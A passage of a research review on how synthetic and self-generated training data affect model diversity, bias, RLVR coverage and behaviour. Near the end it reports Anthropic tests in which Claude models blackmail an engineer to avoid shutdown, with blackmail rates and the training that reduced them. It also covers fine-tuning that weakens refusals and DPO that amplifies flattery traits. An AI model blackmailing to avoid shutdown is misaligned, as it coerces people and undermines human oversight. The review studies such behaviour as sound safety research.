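The effect of human data also depends on its properties. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations on Twitter and Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Each generation added a mixture of generated and new human text to a growing pool. They trained the next model on 4,000 examples from that pool, starting from a base model picked at random from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

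On a general collection of tweets, quality and semantic diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. Both fell further at an eighth and a quarter, and the losses levelled off at about a half. Quality and diversity also fell on one Reddit collection, but they fell little on another and on a set of tweets by US senators. On Wikipedia, the losses were largest at intermediate shares of synthetic text. Kovač and colleagues tentatively attribute this to an interaction between the human data and the models' biases.

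To find out why the collections differed, the researchers divided four of them into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each, one with an eighth of the added text synthetic and one with a quarter. They then used regression to relate each cluster's properties to its losses of quality and diversity. Clusters with high lexical diversity lost more, and this result was statistically significant in 11 of 18 regressions. Higher-quality clusters lost less. Semantically diverse clusters lost less quality overall, and less diversity within some collections. These are correlations, and the clusters may have differed in other ways. If these correlations hold generally, data that expresses a few ideas in many ways is at more risk than data that contains many ideas.

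When Kovač and colleagues trained models on all three kinds of text together, the properties of one kind rarely affected the others. Only three of the 21 significant relationships linked one kind to another. A narrow set of training examples for one task may therefore do little damage to other tasks, at least when the prompts make clear which kind of text to write.

The senators' tweets give direct evidence about the tail. Over the generations, strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing tweets became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the share of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. The average could hide this change, since with starting data that leaned moderately left, it moved further left by the end even as extreme tweets on both sides were disappearing.

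### Strong and weak skills

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, report that repeated instruction tuning on synthetic data strengthened skills a model already had and often left its weak skills unimproved or worse. They call this a polarisation of competence. On GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B improved on questions about data and money but got worse at algebra and scheduling.

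The study used a language model to list the skills that each question requires. It then used the tested model's right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that the model had mastered each skill, using a method from educational testing called DINA. This method assumes that anyone who has mastered all the required skills will nearly always answer correctly, here with a 90 per cent chance, and that anyone else will succeed only by guessing, with a 10 per cent chance. No expert checked the skill labels. The study also compared the model before training with the model after synthetic training, so training on human data alone might have produced the same polarisation.

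Their remedy, KITE, writes new questions for the skills that the model seems to lack. To get less predictable questions, it changes how the model samples each token. If a token v has probability q(v) and is ranked r(v) among the candidates, KITE samples it with probability proportional to

q(v) · r(v)^0.75.

If there were only two candidate tokens, with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the second would rise to about 16 per cent. Lower-ranked tokens get a much larger boost.

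KITE generates 2,000 questions per round and keeps 500. The model answers each question ten times, and KITE measures how many different meanings the answers express, using a score closely related to the Vendi score that gives less weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability. KITE selects questions that score between the 20th and 80th percentiles, because a question whose answers all agree is probably too easy or one the model gets confidently wrong, while a question whose answers vary widely may be too hard for the model. GPT-5 mini supplies verified answers.

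Luo and colleagues tested five models over five rounds. They started each round from the same original model and trained it on all the human data plus all the synthetic data so far. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | Human data plus Self-Instruct | Human data plus KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
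| Qwen 3 1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Every model did slightly worse when trained on both human and Self-Instruct data than on human data alone, though still better than before training. KITE improved on the human-only result by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Its lead over the best alternative was larger than the variation between runs for all five models on GSM8K, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

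Most of KITE's benefit came from choosing suitable questions. For Llama 3 8B, leaving out the weakness diagnosis lowered performance by 2.0 points, and replacing the measure of meaning with token entropy lowered it by 1.3. Removing the unusual sampling rule lowered it by only 0.3, though that rule may matter more for open-ended text. When Luo and colleagues retrained the same model on generated Wikipedia-style text, its perplexity on human text rose every round with ordinary high-temperature sampling but stayed stable with KITE.

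In a longer run with Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy kept rising for nine rounds, by smaller and smaller amounts. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the skill diagnosis after using KITE, so the higher averages don't show that KITE repaired the weak skills.

### Gender bias in synthetic biographies

Average accuracy can also hide a loss of accuracy on people who are unusual in their profession. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on 27,752 human biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then ran five rounds of continued pretraining on biographies generated by the latest model.

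The experiment used two methods to generate text. Seeded generation kept the first 30 tokens of a human biography and had the model finish it, so about half of the average text was synthetic. Few-shot generation showed the model three human examples and had it write a complete biography. The seeded texts were closer to human ones in embedding space, while the few-shot texts had a richer vocabulary.

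To test for bias, the researchers had the model match each biography to the person's real profession or a related one, such as nurse or physician. The gender gap is the root mean square, across all professions, of the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25 per cent of the answers right.

| Training | Gender gap (points) | MMLU (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
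|---|---|---|---|
| One round on human text | 13.2 | 42.1 | 80.1 |
| Five rounds on human text | 12.6 | 34.6 | 74.3 |
| One human round, then five seeded, fresh start each round | 17.9 | 39.1 | 78.0 |
| One human round, then five few-shot, fresh start each round | 18.9 | 37.3 | 81.8 |
| One human round, then five seeded, weights carried over | 19.4 | 32.1 | 77.4 |
| One human round, then five few-shot, weights carried over | 13.5 | 24.6 | 71.7 |

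Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before general ability collapses. In the human-only run, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points, which supports their claim about bias. But the MMLU score also fell by 7.5 points in that run, so much of the loss of general knowledge seems to come from prolonged training on biographies rather than from synthetic text.

Seeding generation with half of a human-written biography gave little protection. When training started afresh each round, the gap was about as large for seeded text as for few-shot text. When the weights carried over between rounds, the gap was smaller for few-shot text, but by then the model was scoring no better than chance on MMLU. The gap had fallen from a peak of 18.8, probably because the model had lost ability in general.

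Male nurses are an example of a tail, since men account for about 9 per cent of the nurse biographies in the test data. In the seeded run with weights carried over, the model's accuracy on male nurses went from 9 to 43 points below its accuracy on female nurses. Figures for single professions fluctuate widely, though. With fresh starts, this gap was 49 points in the fourth round and 12 in the fifth.

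Perplexity did not indicate a problem. It improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded run with weights carried over between rounds, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows only that the text had become easier to predict.

In a broader study, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that models' traits seldom grow in this way. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, and then trained successive models on the outputs. With SFT and a fresh start each round, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In a version with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. The few increases were fragile. For example, superstitious optimism grew in one set-up with 24 initial examples but almost vanished with 26.

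DPO, however, often amplified the trait until it was extreme when each round continued from the previous round's weights. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Starting afresh each round mostly prevented the amplification. They counted a trait as amplified only if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so they could have missed a moderate increase in bias like the one in the biographies.

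### Training on correct solutions

A model can also train on its own solutions to problems with known answers, after a check has removed the wrong ones. This process, often called self-improvement, favours easy problems for the same reason that rejection sampling from a teacher does. A problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time contributes, on average, 18 times as many solutions as one it solves 5 per cent of the time.

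Repetition can widen this difference. Suppose training on those solutions raises the success rate on the easy problem from 90 to 95 per cent and lowers the rate on the hard one from 5 to 3 per cent. The ratio of their contributions then rises from 18:1 to about 32:1. With eight attempts, the chance that the hard problem contributes no solutions rises from 66 to 78 per cent. When that happens, the problem stays in the collection, but the training data includes no solutions to it.

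*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first round of training used human solutions. In each later round, the latest model attempted every problem, and its correct solutions became the training data for a fresh copy of the base model. The generated data had shorter solutions and fewer difficult problems than the human data. Accuracy usually stopped improving after about three rounds.

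Adding a human solution to every problem that the model had failed raised accuracy, which suggests that the missing problems mattered. But the gain could also have come from the human data itself. Ding and colleagues then tried to recover the hard problems, which they defined as those the model solved less than half the time, by sampling. They compared giving the model up to 128 unaided attempts with showing it the opening steps of the reference solution and revealing more after each failure.

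The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics datasets after four rounds. The figures in brackets are coverage, the percentage of training problems with at least one correct solution.

| Model | Human solutions only | Eight attempts per problem | Hard problems retried unaided | Hard problems retried with opening steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0 | 21.5 (53) | 23.8 (81) | 25.9 (82) |
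| Llama 3 8B | 37.3 | 36.9 (69) | 37.6 (89) | 41.6 (90) |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 50.0 | 52.2 (80) | 52.4 (92) | 55.0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3 | 25.2 (62) | 28.3 (85) | 31.2 (87) |

Retrying without help improved every average, but for two of the models the gain over the basic loop was less than one point. Giving the models the opening steps of a human-written solution helped more and took only 20% to 40% as many attempts. This method also added human reasoning to the data, and it requires a written solution to each problem.

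High coverage did not guarantee high accuracy. When Ding and colleagues gave the models the final answer as a hint, coverage rose to between 98 and 99.5 per cent, but all four models ended up less accurate than when the hint was the opening steps. On MATH, the hardest of the three datasets, Llama 3 scored 15.0 per cent after training on human solutions, 14.4 after training on its own solutions from up to 64 unaided retries, and 9.7 with up to 128. This may be because the check covered only the final answer. A correct answer reached after a hundred failures is more likely than one reached on the first try to be a lucky guess with faulty reasoning, but it still enters the training data.

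### Reinforcement learning as a continuous loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes RLVR as a single loop of data generation and training, since each new group of attempts comes from the model's latest weights. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing pass@k before and after RLVR. According to Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, they found across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task that RLVR can improve single-attempt results, but that the base model solves more problems when both models get many attempts.

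Suppose a base model solves half of a set of problems 50 per cent of the time and the other half 2 per cent of the time, and RLVR raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 26 to 45 per cent. But pass@256 falls from over 99 per cent to 50, because the base model solved nearly every hard problem at least once in 256 attempts and the trained model solves none of them.

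Zhou attributes the loss to small groups of attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but a group of eight has a 92 per cent chance of containing no successes. The model learns nothing about the problem from such a group. Updates from easier problems still change the same weights and make the model more likely to use its usual approaches, so it can lose the rare solution before training has rewarded it often enough.

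The usual KL-regularised training objective doesn't require this loss, because at its optimum the success rate rises on every problem that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Zhou attributes the loss to the limited number of attempts that training uses in practice.

Zhou tested a correction to RLVR on Qwen2.5 7B with competition mathematics problems. Before training on a problem, the method samples eight attempts from the original base model. If at least one is right, RLVR proceeds as usual. Otherwise, the method drops the reward for that problem and penalises the model for moving away from the base model's answers. In three training runs, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage over many attempts compared with ordinary RLVR. As Zhou had predicted, the model trained with ordinary RLVR stopped solving problems that the base model could solve only rarely.

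These results support the finding by Yue and colleagues that RLVR can shrink the set of problems a model can solve. They also suggest that this shrinkage is avoidable, since a small change to the training preserved rare solutions. However, the experiment covers only one model and one subject, and the method is meant only to protect solutions that the base model already has. Zhou expects new solutions to require a teacher, a search procedure or another outside source.

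Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability. If a problem has a short numerical answer that a model guesses correctly 1 per cent of the time, 256 attempts have about a 92 per cent chance of including a right answer without any valid reasoning. A fall in pass@256 may therefore partly reflect fewer lucky guesses. Distinguishing this from a loss of reasoning ability requires checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

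*Agentic Large Language Models* is more favourable to RLVR and describes DeepSeek's version as a way for models to develop reasoning skills on their own. Both accounts could be right about the same training run, because a reasoning method that a base model uses once in a thousand attempts will look like a new skill once training has made it routine. This is why comparisons with the base model matter, including those using the Olmo 3 checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone.

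### Comparison with production post-training

Most of these experiments train a model on the outputs of another with the same size and ability. Olmo 3 Think instead learned from the outputs of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A stronger teacher can provide solutions that the student would almost never find, much as the opening steps did in Ding and colleagues' experiments. Such a teacher can also have its own gaps and habits, which self-training experiments don't measure.

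Guo and Ding and their colleagues reused the same prompts in every round, which kept whole topics from disappearing but also kept new ones out, whereas developers add prompts from users and newer datasets. Developers also filter the answers, and the experiments give mixed evidence about filters. A grammar check made the stories less varied, while KITE improved accuracy with answers verified by an outside model. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this verification adds some distillation, so their models were not improving entirely on their own.

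Developers run few full cycles of retraining, so the first round is more relevant to them than the twentieth. In the first round, the gender gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four synthetic settings that Proskurina and colleagues tried. But their model had only half a billion parameters, and they trained it on one kind of document.

Kovač and colleagues point out that, unlike models in a closed chain, real models learn from networks of other models and may lose users if they write badly. Roe and colleagues consider continual DPO a plausible simplification of a provider repeatedly updating a deployed model on new user preferences, which makes trait growth in that setting more worrying than the rare cases of it under SFT.

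The RLVR experiments are the closest to production training because developers use the same loop of attempts, checks and updates. Developers can also filter out problems that the model already solves reliably, as Olmo 3's developers did. This leaves more of the training for harder problems but doesn't protect solutions too rare to appear in a group of attempts.

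## Experiments that compare human, single-model and multi-model training data

Researchers can test whether synthetic data reduces variety by training copies of one model on different data and comparing the results. If the copies differ only in who wrote their training answers, that difference must explain any gap in the results. In practice, people's answers also differ from models' answers in length, style and quality, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of who wrote them.

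### Answers from people, one model and several models

Schaffelder and Gatt (2026), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had models write new answers to the prompts in Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts with human-written answers. One Llama 3.1 model answered every prompt for the single-model version, and four models of similar size each answered a quarter of them for the multi-model version. The researchers then fine-tuned the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct on the different sets with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Both Llamas were already post-trained, so the experiment measures what further SFT does to a finished assistant.

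The models' answers averaged 243 tokens, and the human answers averaged 79. To compare vocabulary at equal length, Schaffelder and Gatt fitted Heaps' law, V(n) = K · n^β, where V(n) is the number of different words in the first n tokens. At a million tokens, the fitted curves give about 64,000 different words for the human answers and 43,000 for those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The table shows the results for the 8-billion model on about 1,500 held-out prompts. Higher diversity scores mean more variety.

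| Training answers | Perplexity of the model's own outputs | Perplexity on human answers | Lexical diversity within an answer | Lexical diversity across answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| One model | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 | 0.957 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 | 0.953 |
| People | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 | 0.968 |

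The untuned Llama produced the first column of scores by rating text from each tuned version. Schaffelder and Gatt treat a lower score as a sign of narrower output. On that reading, tuning on one model's answers narrowed the Llama's output slightly, four models' answers widened it slightly, and human answers widened it a great deal.

But this kind of perplexity also rises when text is merely unfamiliar to the scoring model. If q is the tuned model's distribution over answers and p is the untuned model's, the average log-perplexity, before dividing by length, is

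−Σ q(y) log p(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p).

Only the entropy H(q) reflects variety. For example, a model that answered every prompt with the same line of Old English would have very high perplexity but no variety.

Much of the rise in perplexity after training on human answers is probably due to the unfamiliar style of human writing. The untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama had a median perplexity of 1.32 on the training answers it wrote itself, 2.60 on those by the other small models and 7.04 on those by people. A Llama that learns to write more like people will therefore produce answers with higher perplexity, even if those answers hardly vary.

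The direct measures of diversity show much smaller differences. For the 8-billion-parameter model, lexical diversity across answers was lowest after training on human data, though this score comes from a sample of only 100 answers. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the opposite, scoring 61.5 after training on human data and 58.4 untuned. The tuned models did not differ significantly in semantic diversity. These scores also measure variety across answers to different prompts, not among answers to the same prompt.

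Perplexity on human answers is better evidence of how well a model covers human writing. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on answers from a single model (itself, sampled at a temperature of 0.7) made it worse at predicting human text, while training it on answers from four models made it better. For the 70-billion-parameter model, perplexity on human answers was 5.9 before tuning, between 4.4 and 5.1 after multi-model training, and between 5.7 and 6.9 after single-model training. The copies trained on human answers did best, but they had an advantage because their training answers and the test answers both came from Dolly.

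The mixture may have helped because it included models with more varied answers, rather than because it had more sources. The single source was always a Llama, and the small Llama's answers were less lexically varied (75.8) than those of the other three small models (83.0 to 86.5). One Gemma or Falcon model might have done as well as the mixture, but no copy was trained on such a model's answers alone. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of source diversity from the broader effect of mixing models with different styles and safety training.

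*From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of varying an SFT dataset. Performance was best when the answers were made as varied as possible at a fine-grained level. The experiment measured performance, so it supports using varied data but doesn't show that varied data leads to varied output.

### Refusals and self-preference after fine-tuning

Schaffelder and Gatt also tested how the tuned models responded to harmful requests, plain and disguised. Refusals are rare in ordinary use, and further training can weaken this behaviour even when the training data is unrelated to harm. Most of the tuned models refused less often than the untuned models, especially when the request was disguised.

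Human data weakened refusals of plain requests more than synthetic data did, but it also lowered the quality of the answers, so many of the harmful ones were of little use. Models trained on synthetic data tended to keep their answer quality. When the source models were small, using one led to more harmful answers than using four, but when they were medium or large, using four led to more harmful answers to disguised requests. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models with different safety habits may give the student conflicting signals. A Llama model judged both harm and quality, and they note that human checks would strengthen these results.

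The source of the data also affected how the tuned models judged text, which matters because developers use models to rank answers for preference data. When the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama compared pairs of news summaries, it favoured its own over other models' by 0.26 on a scale where zero means no preference. This bias fell to 0.19 after tuning on single-model data, 0.16 after multi-model data and about zero after human data. The bias was much weaker when the judges rated summaries one at a time.

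### Summaries written by people and by a teacher model

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines how to adapt a model to a new kind of text when human preference judgements exist only for an old one. In its summarisation test, the human judgements covered Reddit posts and the new domain was news articles.

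In pseudo-labelling, one of their methods, a teacher model produces the missing data. The teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote up to three summaries of each news article, and for preference training the researchers treated each one as better than the original human summary. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and sampled sixteen summaries for each of 500 articles, so the scores below measure variety among summaries of the same article. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 nano preferred the model's summary to the human one.

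| SFT data | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Win rate on news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries of Reddit posts | 0.86 | 0.46 | 36.1 |
| Human summaries of news | 0.77 | 0.30 | 54.9 |
| Human summaries of both | 0.87 | 0.31 | 57.3 |
| Teacher's summaries of news | 0.51 | 0.07 | 83.4 |

The model trained only on Reddit had the most varied summaries, but it was also the worst at the task, so some of its variety was probably error. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on news, because they started from the same weights and learned from the same collection of articles. Semantic diversity was 0.30 for the model trained on human summaries and 0.07 for the one trained on the teacher's. An average distance of 0.07 means the sixteen summaries of an article were close to paraphrases of each other.

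This is strong evidence that data from a single teacher can reduce variety, but it is less clear that the reduction did harm. Good summaries of one article should resemble each other, and Karouzos and colleagues note that lower logical diversity is desirable here because it suggests that the summaries report the same facts. The judge also preferred the teacher's summaries to the human ones in 96.5 per cent of a sample of 200 pairs. Human summaries that were equally polished and uniform might also have made the model's output less varied.

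Part of the loss of variety seems to have been unnecessary. Semantic diversity stayed at 0.07 after further training on the teacher's data with DPO, but was 0.25 after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares groups of the model's own attempts. The GRPO model still had a win rate of 80.2 per cent on news, so a model can produce summaries that are less alike and that a judge likes almost as much.

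The model trained with DPO on teacher data also repeated the teacher's phrasing across unrelated articles. Its summaries of articles on food fads, a Greek island and football technology all began with "The article discusses" and continued with what the author argued or recommended. About 10 per cent of its summaries followed this pattern, compared with 10.5 per cent of the teacher's and about 0.2 per cent of both human summaries and those from a model trained on Reddit. The repetition did not lower the win rate because a judge that sees one summary at a time cannot detect it.

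The researchers also cut the teacher data to a tenth of its size. The win rate after SFT was almost unchanged, at 83.7 per cent, so a student can learn a teacher's way of doing a task from a fairly small sample. They did not report diversity for the smaller set.

### Adding one metaphor to the training data

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that SFT mostly reveals and strengthens preferences the base model already had. They tested this by changing individual training examples and checking what the model then produced.

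Fortier and colleagues used the task of writing a metaphor about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors about other topics. These 30 taught the model the form "[topic] is a …" without using any of the images they planned to study. They then sampled 100 metaphors for each topic.

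The model still usually compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, though no image clearly dominated for hope. Averaged over the five topics, the most common image made up 39 per cent of the outputs. Since none of these four images appeared in the metaphor examples, Fortier and colleagues conclude that the preferences came from pretraining.

In the next set of runs, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor per topic, paired with the same instruction they later used as the test prompt. When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1 to 12 per cent. The final condition used food images that the model had never produced, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten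 at noon". None of these became common in the outputs, and 48 per cent of the metaphors for time were still about rivers. The tested checkpoint came from the fourteenth pass through the data, so the model had trained on the sandwich sentence about fourteen times.

The result did not depend on LoRA. With full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, none of the samples contained the food images. Changing the temperature and the nucleus threshold raised or lowered the share of the most common image but rarely changed which image was most common.

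In separate runs on the topic of time, the sandwich metaphor began to appear in the model's output once the training set contained five to seven copies of it, which is less than 1 per cent of the set. A river metaphor appeared with only one copy.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can amplify convergence but not introduce it, and that more varied instruction data might not solve the problem. The single-example results support only the narrower claim that one unusual example has little effect against a strong existing preference. The repetition test shows that training can introduce an implausible image if the image appears often enough in the data. Data from one teacher is likely to contain many such repetitions.

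Summaries beginning "The article discusses" were about fifty times as common after training on a teacher's data as after training on Reddit. One could call this amplification, since a base model gives nearly any sensible sentence some probability. But to a reader, a phrase that goes from one summary in 500 to one in ten is a new habit. Whether training introduces or amplifies a phrase therefore depends partly on where one sets the threshold.

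The experiment also used only one base model, one task and about a thousand examples, while SFT sets for commercial assistants can contain millions. Pretraining text is full of clichéd metaphors about time, so the base model's preferences on this task were unusually strong. Fortier and colleagues say they did not test large shifts in the whole dataset, which is what happens when a developer replaces human answers with a teacher model's.

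### Convergence in base models

If the preferences already exist after pretraining, prompting alone should reveal them. Fortier and colleagues tested three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, on the same five topics. A plain prompt introduced a metaphor for the model to complete. A second prompt listed three well-known metaphors first. A third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt to imitate an assistant.

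Outputs varied most with the plain prompt, which produced metaphors such as time as a rubber band and as a worm, and least with the assistant prompt. With the assistant prompt, Llama called time a river in 87 per cent of outputs, while Olmo and Qwen called it a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. The few friendly words in that prompt were enough to produce much of the narrowing that people usually attribute to post-training.

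One interpretation is that the plain prompt doesn't specify who is writing, so a base model spreads its probability over poets, bloggers, schoolchildren and helpful assistants. Their combined output is varied, even though each writer may have predictable habits. Assistant-style wording shifts the probability towards one writer, and SFT would make that shift permanent. On this account, the base model already contains the assistant's clichés, but post-training still causes the loss of variety that users see, because it removes the other writers.

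The choice of examples in the prompt also mattered. When the prompt gave three very common metaphors, 99 per cent of Llama's metaphors about time used a river or a thief. When it gave three less conventional ones, 29 per cent did, and the rest used 26 other images. For some topics, the most common image also changed between training stages. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may have several competing preferences, and that different prompts or SFT data bring out different ones. If so, the training data could matter more than their main conclusion implies.

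A base model's preferences may come partly from synthetic text. Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on some instruction data, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen 3 converged with less guidance because it had been trained on more assistant-like text. They did not examine the pretraining data, so their results do not rule out that earlier models' writing influenced these preferences.

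Training data can also change how varied a student model's outputs are, even when it contains no relevant examples. *On the Transfer of Output Diversity via Synthetic Data in Language Models* reports that training on number sequences written by a model partly passed on tendencies in how that model distributes its outputs. The researchers tested this by looking at choice of nouns. Stronger fine-tuning on synthetic data sometimes caused collapse, while lighter training over several generations preserved diversity and even raised it slightly. If number sequences can pass on these tendencies, checking the data for repeated phrases and ideas would miss part of what a student learns from its teacher.

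### Human and model preferences

The experiments so far mostly vary who writes the answers, but developers also choose whether people or models judge which answer is better. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared existing models trained on human and model preferences, but did not train their own.

The researchers used five pairs of open models, each model with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had gone through preference training, and the other had gone through less or none. The researchers simulated groups of people by changing the temperature or by placing a persona or other text before the question, and gave these groups two psychology tests.

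In the first experiment, each simulated person twice named the colour that they most associated with a word. If each person's two choices for "obligation" are close together but different people's choices are far apart, the group contains people with different ideas. If the choices vary as much within one person as between people, everyone could be drawing from the same distribution. Murthy and colleagues therefore scored each group by the difference between the two amounts of variation, divided by √2 and averaged over people and words. Real people scored 15.8, far above every model. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, a small change compared with the gap between people and models.

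In the second test, people and models answered questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. A clustering method used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered it by about 0.08 on average across the models, though the Gemma models were an exception in some settings. A few models without preference training reached the human level.

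The study cannot show whether human or model preferences do more damage. Only one of the models, Llama 2 Chat, had learned from human preferences. The model it was to be compared with, the Llama 2 base model, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both tests. They say the effect of replacing human preferences with synthetic ones remains unknown. A controlled test would have people and models judge the same candidate answers, then train identical models on each group's choices.

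The summarisation experiment shows that human judgements can reduce a model's diversity without synthetic ones. Karouzos and colleagues took the model trained on human summaries of Reddit posts and applied DPO with human preferences from the same domain. Semantic diversity on news articles fell from 0.46 to 0.24, while the win rate rose from 36.1 to 58.1 per cent. The outcome depended on the starting point and the method. After SFT on human news summaries, DPO with the same Reddit preferences left diversity unchanged at 0.30. When applied to the Reddit-trained model, KTO, which uses separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, lowered diversity only from 0.46 to 0.41.

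The teacher-made preference pairs can't be used to compare judges. The teacher's answer always won, so the preferred answers and the labels changed together. SFT on the teacher's answers reduced diversity to 0.07 before preference training began, so those answers were enough to cause the loss of diversity.

### Behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Narrow training data can also leave a model unprepared for situations that the data doesn't cover. Anthropic met this problem in tests that place a model in fictional ethical dilemmas, including some where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models with different kinds of data.

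The most direct method trained the model on synthetic scenarios much like the test. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a blog that summarises the work, this brought blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to zero. But according to a passage quoted by skybrian-links, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations far from its training data, and did so much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The original test alone would not have revealed this remaining misbehaviour.

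Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Unlike in the test, the model itself is not under threat. According to ice-ice-bear, about 3 million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and gave better results on a separate alignment assessment. The advice data was so unlike the test that memorised answers can't easily explain the improvement.

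Models also behaved better when the training responses included the reasons for an answer. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses to test-like scenarios reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent, while adding ethical deliberation to the responses reduced it to 3 per cent. The scenarios were the same, so their variety cannot explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on fictional stories about a well-behaved AI. This reduced misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level, although the material was unrelated to the test scenarios. Adding a broader range of safety-related training environments also helped good behaviour carry over to new situations.

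These comparisons show that synthetic data can shape a model's behaviour in cases that do not appear in the data, and that the content and breadth of the data can matter more than its quantity. They do not measure how varied a model's outputs are, and a model that behaves well everywhere may still produce quite uniform ones.

The effect of fine-tuning data also depends on what the model learned earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, in which models are trained on synthetic documents about the principles they are meant to follow. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described. A comparison of SFT datasets on one base model may therefore give different results on another.

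## Diversity measured stage by stage in open models

Some developers publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of post-training. Researchers can send the same prompts to every checkpoint, sample many answers from each and see at which stage the variety falls. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this method covers models trained at full scale for general use. The checkpoints used in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) include sets for Olmo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. The first three come from the Allen Institute for AI, so much of what researchers know about individual stages reflects one organisation's methods.

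In an early comparison of stages, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF helped a model handle unfamiliar kinds of input better than SFT did, but reduced the diversity of its outputs. Because they compared RLHF with SFT, the result did not show how much diversity SFT itself removes.

Answering that question requires a comparison with the base model, which is hard to make fairly. A base model continues text instead of answering, so researchers have to prompt it differently. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) samples four stages of Olmo 2. It gives the base model the bare prompt and gives the other checkpoints the same prompt in a chat template. The base model may then ramble or start a new topic, and a diversity score can count this as variety.

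SFT also changes much besides diversity. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that Olmo 2 7B failed a recall test 194 times out of 400 before SFT and 58 times after, with little change at later stages. A large jump at SFT is therefore normal on any test that requires a model to follow instructions. The paper notes that such comparisons are observational and do not isolate the effect of any one training objective.

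### Three lines of Olmo 3

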